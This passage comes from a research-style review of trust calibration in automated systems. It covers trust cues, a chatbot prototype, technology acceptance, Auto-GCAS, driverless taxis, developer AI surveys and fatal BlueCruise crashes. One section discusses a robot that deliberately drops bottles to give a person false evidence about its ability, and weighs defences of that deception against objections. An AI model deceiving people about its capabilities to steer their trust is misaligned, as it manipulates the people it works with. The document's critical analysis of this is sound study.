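The group without a cue barely changed its behaviour, despite the thunder and the gauge. This differs from McGuirl and Sarter's finding that pilots made good use of a continuous confidence display, but the drone participants had only a few minutes to learn what the gauge meant. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect.

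The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, but they were about as large as the change in behaviour would produce. Someone who inspects 63% of the road by hand with 86% accuracy, and leaves the rest to automation that is right half the time, should be right about 73% of the time. The groups had only 18 to 29 people each, partly because 78 of the 194 people who started flew off the route and ran out of time. However, the written-warning group scored significantly better than the group without a cue on a measure of how well people told roads with potholes from roads without them.

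The experiment did not measure whether participants' trust became more accurate. Because they had only two buttons, they could respond to a message that one choice was poor by pressing the other, without learning that storms impair the drone's inspection. Removing the cues and then changing the weather again would have shown whether they had learned this. The experiment also tested only overtrust, and the system could identify that it was worse than the user because the researchers had arranged the task that way.

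Later studies have tested other ways of deciding when to intervene. *Pred-RC*, the method in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023), predicts how a cue would affect the user's decision to rely on the AI and omits cues that would make little difference. The quality of people's decisions hardly fell when Pred-RC chose which cues to omit, but it fell more when cues were omitted at random. This suggests that users can manage with fewer cues, but both conditions used some cues, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cues themselves helped.

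*Adjust for Trust* has users rate their trust after each interaction, and changes the AI's next recommendation only if the rating is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. When trust is low, for example, it adds information supporting the AI's prediction. The paper reports that a user's latest rating was correlated with their reliance in the next interaction, and that such interventions can reduce inappropriate reliance. But extra support for a prediction, like an explanation, helps only when the prediction is right.

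Warmsley and colleagues tested how much a closed-loop system improves when it estimates its own confidence more accurately. Sixteen engineers and scientists at the researchers' own laboratory labelled images with two classifiers, each 80% accurate. Both classifiers prompted the participant for help when their confidence was low. One took its confidence from the raw probability output by its neural network, and the other used a second network trained to predict whether the first network was right.

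In the first round, eight participants labelled 95% of images correctly when working with the classifier that was better at assessing itself, compared with 90% with the other classifier. With the better self-assessing classifier, they took over unnecessarily on about 4 of 50 images instead of 9, and let about 2 errors through instead of 5. They also reported 34% more trust. A second round, which took predicted trust into account in deciding when to ask for help, gave similar results. Both classifiers were part of a loop in each round, so the experiment shows the value of accurate self-assessment, not of the loop itself.

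The first round also used a rule that could have made overtrust worse. If the classifier asked for help and the person refused, it lowered the confidence level at which it would ask again, so someone who wrongly ignored its requests would receive fewer of them. A system that adapts to its user has to take into account whether the user's behaviour is right, or it will adapt to their mistakes.

### The CRiDiT prototype

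In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (September 2026) reported on a chatbot designed to run all four steps together. Fifteen people each used it in one session of hiring, financial or legal work, producing 144 logged steps. The chatbot calculates one score for the user's trust and another for its own trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The trust score is based mainly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and partly on the user's ratings. The trustworthiness score is based on evidence of the chatbot's strengths and failures.

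The prototype subtracts the second score from the first. It shows a warning if the gap is larger than the threshold, which was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. It may also instruct the language model to correct or explain its answer.

Ding and colleagues checked the prototype against requirements they had written beforehand and found three departures:

- **The starting score did not reflect the task.** They set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "undertrust" before the chatbot had answered anything. The message for this state told users that they could rely on the system.
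- **Lower thresholds did not make the prototype more sensitive where the risk was higher.** Legal tasks had the lowest threshold because they carried the most risk, but they crossed it least often, at 64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance. The gaps in the legal sessions were simply smaller.
- **The policy chose a less effective response to overtrust.** It prescribed explanations, but added explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while corrections narrowed it in all six.

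The thresholds were also very small for a trust score based on questionnaires. Answering every question in the initial questionnaire one point higher on its seven-point scale would raise a person's starting score by 0.17, more than twice the largest threshold.

The third departure doesn't show that corrections improved users' trust. A corrected answer counted as evidence in the chatbot's favour, so it raised the trustworthiness score and could close the gap even if the user's trust didn't fall. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose. The warnings had little visible effect. When overtrusting users saw only a warning, their trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

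The prototype also depended on a hidden human operator, who chose when to introduce faults and when to correct them. The operator's judgements supplied the evidence for the chatbot's trustworthiness score. Eight of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a drop in the user's trust, which might have recovered without them. The timing of the scores also created gaps between them, because the trustworthiness score changed before the user saw the answer and the user's trust score changed afterwards.

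A working prototype shows that software can calculate a gap and respond to it. Showing a benefit would require comparing users who had the feedback loop with similar users who didn't, on an outcome such as how often they accepted wrong legal advice. Ding and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they say their study was not designed to establish causal effects. They plan to replace the operator with automatically collected evidence and assign interventions at random.

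### A robot that fails on purpose

The robot can carry bottles, but it deliberately drops three so that the person will take the glass. This gives the person false evidence about the robot's ability. The plan depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people don't expect a robot that shares their goal to deceive them. The ethical objection is that the robot manipulates the person by misleading them instead of giving them a reason, even though it may lead them to the right action.

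One defence of the robot's behaviour is that it is meant to match the person's trust to what the robot can do. The person was about to let it break a glass, would probably have wanted to prevent that, and lost very little. The arm couldn't speak, and anything it did first would have affected the person's trust.

A robot that moves the bottles first also influences trust, but through real successes, so influence alone is not the problem. The claim about accuracy is harder to defend, because after the staged failures the person may be right to distrust the robot with the glass but now trusts it too little with bottles. The next time the two clear a table, the person may move the bottles unnecessarily. The model does not capture this because it treats trust as a single number covering every object, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

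The planner maximizes points, so it promotes accurate trust only when doing so earns more of them. If a company awarded points for every task that customers left to its robot, the same method could produce overtrust.

Designers can usually prevent the accident more honestly. A robot whose software predicts that it will drop the glass could turn on a red light or leave the glass where it is. The arm failed on purpose only because its designers had given it no other way to lower trust.

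Telling people beforehand that some failures might be deliberate would remove much of the deception but weaken the effect. Suppose a capable robot drops 5% of bottles by accident and a clumsy one drops 50%. Seeing a bottle fall then multiplies the odds that the robot is clumsy by ten. If people know that either robot also deliberately drops 30% of the bottles it would otherwise have carried, the rates become about 34% and 65%, and a fall multiplies the odds by only about two. Real failures would become less useful as warnings by the same amount. If people instead knew that the robot staged failures only before tasks it would probably get wrong, a falling bottle would be a useful signal, but the red light would be useful too.

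People could also agree in general terms that the robot might mislead them for a stated purpose, as employees accept that their employer will hold fire drills without notice. Explaining the trick afterwards could correct their view of how well the robot handles bottles, though the trick would probably work less well the next time.

Other closed-loop designs lose less of their effect when the system discloses them. A written warning works because the user reads it, and a robot could announce that it will start with the easy objects. A car that takes a longer route to build its driver's trust is a harder case, because the driver may not think the extra time is worthwhile. She can decide only if the car tells her what it is doing and offers the shorter route.

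Consent means less when an employee could lose their job for refusing. An employer that installs a closed-loop system also gets a running estimate of how much each employee trusts the system, and could use that estimate to judge them. Even if the system never deceives employees, they would need to know who can see the estimate and what it may affect.

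## Trust and the adoption of autonomous systems

People can rely on an autonomous system too much or too little only after they or their employer decides to use it. Trust is one of several influences on that decision, and use can grow while trust falls. Even so, companies and governments that want more people to adopt these systems often treat low trust as the main obstacle.

### Trust in models of technology acceptance

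Researchers usually study adoption with a technology-acceptance model. Fred Davis introduced the original in 1989 to explain why people did or didn't use new software at work. In his model, people intend to use a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use, and ease of use also makes it seem more useful. Later versions add trust and perceived risk. A simple version is:

intention to use = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use + b₃ × trust − b₄ × perceived risk + error

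Researchers estimate the weights (the b's) from questionnaires. The weight on trust can understate its effect, because trust may also change the other terms. Suppose one extra point of trust adds 0.2 points to intention directly and 0.4 points to perceived usefulness, and each point of perceived usefulness adds 0.5 points to intention. The total effect is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, twice the direct effect. But people may also come to trust a system because they find it useful, and researchers can't tell from a single survey which way the influence runs.

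Surveys regularly find that people who trust a technology more are more likely to intend to use it. In a 2015 paper, Jong Kyu Choi and Yong Gu Ji surveyed drivers and found that usefulness and trust were the main predictors of whether people intended to use a self-driving car. A 2011 meta-analysis by Kewen Wu and colleagues also linked trust with intention across many kinds of technology, though the strength of the link depended on who took part and what the technology was for.

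Intention to use a system is weaker evidence of adoption than actual use. Many respondents have never had the chance to use the system, and the questions about trust and intention often overlap, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' studies. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review of research on many kinds of behaviour found an average correlation of .53 between what people intended and what they did. If trust and intention correlate at .50, and trust affects use only through intention, then trust and use should correlate at about .27 (.50 × .53), and trust would account for about 7% of the differences in use. Thomas Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of experiments found that interventions that changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36.

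### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments measured choices instead of intentions, and they seem to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting business students' performance from their applications. Participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, and then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The model made smaller errors, but participants lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

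Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then revise it after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

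Someone who guesses 160 pounds, receives advice of 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The results differ partly because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, while many of Dietvorst's did. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed. In Logg's study, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, as Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence would predict. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

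Later research has found that trust also depends on the task. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seemed objective. A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for treating someone as an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person.

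Giving people some control also helps. In later experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### Fighter pilots and a system that takes the controls

Many US fighter pilots opposed a system that would stop them from flying into the ground, even though they had strong reasons to want it. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a working F-16 hit the ground, killing 24 people. Such accidents can happen when a pilot becomes disoriented or loses consciousness in a hard turn. When a crash is imminent, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it can save them only if they accept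 it.

Engineers had been working on the Air Force's collision avoidance system since at least 1983. Slides released as ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite the lives it could save. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots to find out what had changed their minds. The most important factor was that the system did not take over when they didn't need it, because they did not want automation to interfere with a mission.

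The designers had ranked their goals to reflect this. The system first had to do no harm, then avoid getting in the pilot's way, and only then prevent a collision. To find out what counted as getting in the way, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

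These flights gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. If that gap were two seconds, a pull-up that began one second before the last moment would neither annoy the pilot nor come too late.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Auto-GCAS can act later because it flies the manoeuvre itself. This let the designers reduce false alarms without missing as many real dangers.

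The test pilots gave other reasons for their trust. They had seen the system work, and it pulled up the way they had been trained to. Two arrows on their display moved toward each other as the aircraft neared the point where the system would act, so the takeover didn't surprise them.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If each pull-up counts as an independent test, a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 560 could still plausibly produce that result.

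The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. By May 2016, the software was on more than 600 aircraft and Air Combat Command had counted four saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the total at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Each count depends on judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easier when a pilot is unconscious in a dive than for most other prevented accidents.

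In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study and found that they also generally trusted the system, though with some healthy scepticism. Reliable performance, including reports of lives saved, had strengthened their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) applied a technology-acceptance model to a survey of 142 operational pilots and found a strong link between how useful they thought the system was and how they used it.

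These findings don't measure exactly how much trust rose. The interviews relied partly on pilots' memories of their earlier opinions, and the 15 test pilots had far more experience with the system than most pilots. Records of how often pilots switched the system off, compared with their trust ratings over several years, would be better evidence of whether trust affected use.

Lyons and colleagues also warned about too much trust. Pilots who believed that the system would always save them might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows can help pilots anticipate the system, but pilots could also use them in a way the designers never intended, to judge how close to the ground they dared to go. Ho and colleagues later found that the arrows had the potential to change how pilots flew.

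### Driverless taxis: riders and everyone else

Unlike pilots, who see Auto-GCAS at work in their own squadrons, most Americans have never been in a driverless taxi, and their trust in self-driving cars has grown more slowly than the service. Waymo, the largest US operator, reported more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, a report on a 2025 survey by the US motoring association AAA, reports that the share of people who said they would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% over roughly the same period. Six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

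Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that 888 adults took part and that the share expressing trust had been 15% in 2022. If the 2024 survey was about the same size, a four-point rise is close to the smallest that would be hard to attribute to chance. More people may be willing to ride in a driverless car than trust one. eDriving's *13% of US drivers would trust riding in self-driving vehicles* (2025) reports that 53% of respondents to the same AAA survey would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi. The other 47%, who might ride or were unsure, far outnumber the 13% who expressed trust.

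Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car* (2026), and 7% of them had ridden in a self-driving car. About 72% of those riders said they would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one.

Riding in a self-driving car may make people more comfortable with the technology, but comfortable people are also more likely to take a ride. The survey figures imply that about 20% of comfortable people had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with fewer than 3% of everyone else. If the comfortable riders already felt that way before their first ride, the whole gap would come from who chose to ride. Riders were also more likely to be young, male, highly educated and well paid, and these groups were more comfortable with the cars in general. Offering free rides to randomly chosen people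 and surveying everyone before and after would show how much a ride changes how comfortable people feel.

Even if riding explains the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, the national average will rise slowly. Doubling the share of riders to 14% would raise it only from about 25% to 28%, assuming new riders are as comfortable as current ones. Knowledge alone may raise it less. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports that 58% of Americans surveyed by J.D. Power could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but an index of their confidence in it had not changed.

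Whether this counts as undertrust depends on how safe the cars are. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. In 2025, they reported in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

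This is good evidence for Waymo's cars in the cities where they operated, though Waymo's own staff did the analysis and police reports miss some human crashes. It can't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. US drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance studied.

Surveys usually ask about self-driving cars in general, although each company's record applies only to its own cars. Someone who distrusts self-driving cars may therefore be too cautious about Waymo in Phoenix but appropriately cautious about a new service with no record. In most of the country, distrust also doesn't amount to disuse, because people have no driverless taxi to refuse.

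Experience also leaves some attitudes unchanged. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did.

### When use rises and trust falls

Software developers have plenty of experience with AI, which seems to have made them more sceptical. About 49,000 developers answered Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

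| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% |

In McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive gives slightly lower figures for trust from the same survey: about 30%, down from about 40%. The fall is about the same size in both accounts.

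The rise in use is larger than the table suggests, because the top row includes people who only planned to use the tools. About 78% already used them in 2025, up from 62% in 2024. Stack Overflow recruited most respondents through its own channels (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*), so the results may not represent all developers.

The survey also doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so trust could fall just because sceptics had started using AI. If only current users answered the trust question, nobody changed their mind, and none of the new users trusted the output, trust would have fallen from 43% to 34%, which is almost the whole decline. Some new users surely did trust it, so their arrival probably explains only part of the fall, and changed opinions the rest.

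The general public shows a similar pattern. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% therefore used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting and more worried as use grew.

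In both surveys, use has risen while trust has fallen, but driverless taxis are an exception. There are several possible explanations for the pattern in the surveys.

A developer can use code she doesn't trust if she can test it quickly. Suppose a function takes her 20 minutes to write, and checking an AI's draft takes 3. If 60% of drafts are good and she writes the rest herself, the average time is 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 minutes. Trying the AI first saves time whenever more than 15% of its drafts are good, if she recognises the bad ones. Waters reports that developers use AI widely for drafting but keep verification and debugging for themselves. Checking becomes harder when an AI agent changes a whole program at once.

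People may use AI mainly where a mistake would do little harm. Stack Overflow's survey supports this, since about three-quarters of developers had no plans to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where an error can take down a live service.

Employers can increase AI use without changing anyone's opinion of it by requiring staff to use it. The chief executive's account of firms extending AI from eager pilot teams to the rest of their staff is consistent with this, but the survey figures don't separate people who have to use AI from those who choose to. If mandates were the main reason trust and use diverged, the two would have diverged much less among freelancers.

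Once a tool is part of someone's routine, they may keep using it out of habit even after their opinion of it falls. Habit can't explain why so many other people have started using it.

Questions about trust and questions about use may not match, since someone can distrust "AI" as a whole and still rely on one tool for one job. This mismatch would explain a steady gap between trust and use better than a growing one.

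For developers, the most convincing explanations are that the output is easy to check and the stakes are low. Under either explanation, trust may have fallen because it became better calibrated, as people learned how often the code is almost, but not quite, right. But neither survey compared trust with the accuracy of the tools people used, and the tools also changed between surveys.

Easy checking is a less convincing explanation for why other workers use AI they distrust. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some of them may distrust AI in general but lack the time or knowledge to check its output, so a low trust score would not mean they were protected from its errors.

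### Is raising trust a sound goal?

Raising trust makes sense when people can choose whether to use a system, evidence shows it would help them, and low trust keeps them from using it. Auto-GCAS met all three conditions. Its designers also raised trust mostly by removing what pilots disliked and letting them see the system work. An advertising campaign might have persuaded pilots to keep it switched on without fixing what they disliked.

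Where people distrust a system for good reason, more trust will increase adoption but leave them worse off. A general increase in trust can help one person and harm another. Suppose a campaign adds 15 points to every nurse's estimate of how often the hospital robot succeeds. Nurse C, who undertrusted it, now expects 93 successes in 100 in the corridors and 65 at the lifts. Her cut-off is 80, so she starts sending it alone along the corridors, as she should. Nurse D had judged the robot correctly, but she now expects 85 successes in 100 at the lifts instead of 70, so she starts sending it there alone, although it fails 30 times in 100.

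In both cases, nurses no longer accompany the robot on half of the trips they used to make with it. A hospital that counted only unaccompanied trips would record the two cases as equally successful. To distinguish them, it would also have to count the trips on which the robot got stuck.

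## Safety evidence from partly automated cars

With Auto-GCAS, the pilot flies and the system monitors for danger. Partly automated cars reverse these roles. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver watches for danger and takes over if the car is about to hit something. SAE International, a standards body, classes such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Carmakers have sold them under names such as BlueCruise (Ford), Super Cruise (General Motors) and Autopilot (Tesla).

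### Watching for a rare failure

SAE's definition of Level 2 allows for hazards that the system can't handle. The driver has to notice these and act within seconds, perhaps after months in which the car has handled everything.

People are poor at spotting hazards they rarely encounter. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the final report on two BlueCruise crashes, cites two laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of traffic. When half the clips contained a hazard, people judged 80% of clips correctly after seeing less than half a second of video. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious.

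A more reliable car therefore gives its driver less practice at catching its mistakes. Suppose a system misses one hazard in 1,000 hours of driving and the driver catches 90% of its misses, which leaves one crash in 10,000 hours. If an improved version misses one in 10,000 hours and the driver, now less watchful, catches only half, there is one crash in 20,000 hours. The improvement halves the number of crashes, but it would have cut them by 90% if the driver had stayed as watchful as before.

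Looking away also slows drivers after they look back. The NTSB describes a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which people drove manually and a hazard appeared just as they looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. When drivers had glanced into the car for less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. When they had glanced for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 75 mph, a car covers 55 feet in that extra half-second.

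### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles in crashes eight days apart.

In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a lit highway. The Ford driver had a clear view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, and a driver ahead of him had avoided it by changing lanes. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

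In Philadelphia, one driver had pulled up behind a disabled car to help. The Ford driver approached through a work zone 27 mph over the limit. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The road's shape allowed a clear view for about 5 seconds at her speed, or nearly 8 at the speed limit. However, another car swerved out of the lane ahead of her and may have blocked her view for part of that time.

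| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Deaths | Driver of the stopped car | Drivers of both stopped cars |
| Ford driver's distraction | Navigation screen | Probably a phone |
| Driver monitor's verdict in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
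| Earlier alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Alcohol and drugs | No signs of intoxication in the Ford driver; the Honda driver had about four times the legal standard for alcohol | Ford driver's blood alcohol an estimated 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08), perhaps worsened by cannabis |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

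The cars did not brake either. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking hard unnecessarily is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can act at higher speeds but needs strong agreement between camera and radar. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night.

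The owner's manual warned that cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, below which the car can slow for a stopped vehicle. A driver who had seen it do so in heavy traffic could reasonably have expected the same on an open highway. Drivers needed to know about the cut-off to adjust their trust in the system to their speed.

Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". According to the journalist David Shepardson, Ford also pointed out that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

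Ford's reply is accurate, but a system that works as designed can still be poorly designed. The NTSB listed Ford's failure to combine BlueCruise properly with its speed-limiting feature as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash. While using BlueCruise, drivers could turn that feature off or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. They could also switch off emergency braking, although neither of these drivers had.

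### How strong is the evidence of overtrust?

The NTSB concluded from the drivers' actions that both relied too much on the automation, as it had with the officers of the Royal Majesty. It interviewed neither driver, and nobody had measured their trust. In the San Antonio case, it cited the driver's glances and the two alerts. It also cited his having bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, which suggested that he understood the system. The driver, however, told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

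Drivers also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars, and someone who drives drunk at 72 mph through a work zone may use a phone even without automation. The two crashes therefore can't show how much the automation added to the danger. Measuring that requires comparing many drivers with and without it.

### Glances and phone use over time

Drivers turn to other tasks more often when partial automation is on. The NTSB cites several on-road studies in which drivers using it handled phones and car screens more often than when driving manually, or looked away from the road for longer.

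Drivers can become more disengaged within weeks of starting to use partial automation. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published the results of a month-long trial with 20 volunteers. Ten of them drove a Volvo with lane centring. By the end of the trial, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers of one model are too few to establish how large the change is in general, and the drivers may have been more careful than usual because they knew cameras were recording them.

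Later work by Reagan and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, found that newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to do considerably more of these activities than older systems from the same carmaker did. This fits the idea that people monitor a system less when it works better, but it doesn't show that they trust it more than they should.

Road conditions complicate such comparisons. Drivers tend to use automation on straight roads in light traffic, where they might also pick up a phone more often when steering themselves. The NTSB cites research in which drivers disengaged from driving more in situations they thought less risky. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads in similar traffic would remove part of this problem. Even then, longer glances away from the road show only that drivers are less ready for a hazard, not how many more of them crash.

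### Do these cars crash less?

Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared crash rates for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had partial automation with rates for the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After allowing for differences in headlights and visibility, she found no reduction in crashes from partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, analyses insurance claims, and in 2024 it also reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Other research that the NTSB cites has found that emergency braking does reduce crashes.

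These comparisons show which cars had the system, but usually not whether it was on. If 10% of a model's crashes happened in the conditions where drivers used the system, and it prevented half of those, total crashes would fall by 5%. A harmful effect would be diluted in the same way. Buyers who pay for the feature may also drive differently from other buyers, and both sets of cars are much older than the latest systems. The results are therefore evidence against a large overall benefit, but they can't show whether a current system makes a motorway journey safer or more dangerous.

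Company mileage figures are even less useful for this purpose. In *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Dnistran reports Ford's total but no comparable crash rate for people driving the same roads by hand. The number of crashes is also uncertain. US carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

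Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes were not built to detect crashes. The difference between these counts therefore partly reflects how well each company collects data.

### How a car checks on its driver

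Older monitoring systems measure the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. They can't detect where the driver is looking, and a weight attached to the wheel can imitate a hand. They may also require very little of this force. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

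Newer systems monitor the driver with a camera. On the Mach-E it sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's head position and gaze, which software assigns to zones such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. The driver counts as attentive only when looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 seconds straight, a warning appears, usually with a chime. The alerts then become more urgent, adding a continuous sound and a vibration or other signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't look back at the windscreen, the car brakes to about 6 mph or stops. Some systems also lock drivers out of the automation for the rest of the trip if they ignore repeated alerts.

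Looking up for a fifth of a second was enough to restart this monitor's 5-second timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 would see the road 4% of the time and never receive an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel 528 feet during each look down.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives cars safety ratings, sets a stricter test. A car must alert the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, or after a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 full seconds. That driver would get an alert during the first look down. If she shortened each look to 2.8 seconds, she would get one after about 11 seconds.

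By the NTSB's count, the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of that time must have come slightly before that 30-second period, because the first alert sounded 29 seconds before impact, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. It is unclear whether he would have triggered the 10-second rule, because the recordings don't show whether he looked ahead for 2 full seconds between the times he looked away.

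The Philadelphia driver's phone exposed a different weakness in the monitor, whose camera pointed at the driver's face and could not capture what lay between the driver and the road. Investigators tested this by seating a man in the same position in another Mach-E and having him look at a phone resting on top of the wheel. The monitor recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

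Monitoring changes what drivers do, though not always in the way designers want. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS gave 14 people a Tesla for a month and found that they received a hands-on-wheel warning every 3.2 miles of Autopilot use on average. The drivers learned to stop the alerts from escalating by responding quickly, often with a nudge of the wheel, which is easy to do without looking up. The trial shows that people learn what a monitor accepts, so the monitor has to test for something close to real attention.

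### Eyes on the road, wrong expectations

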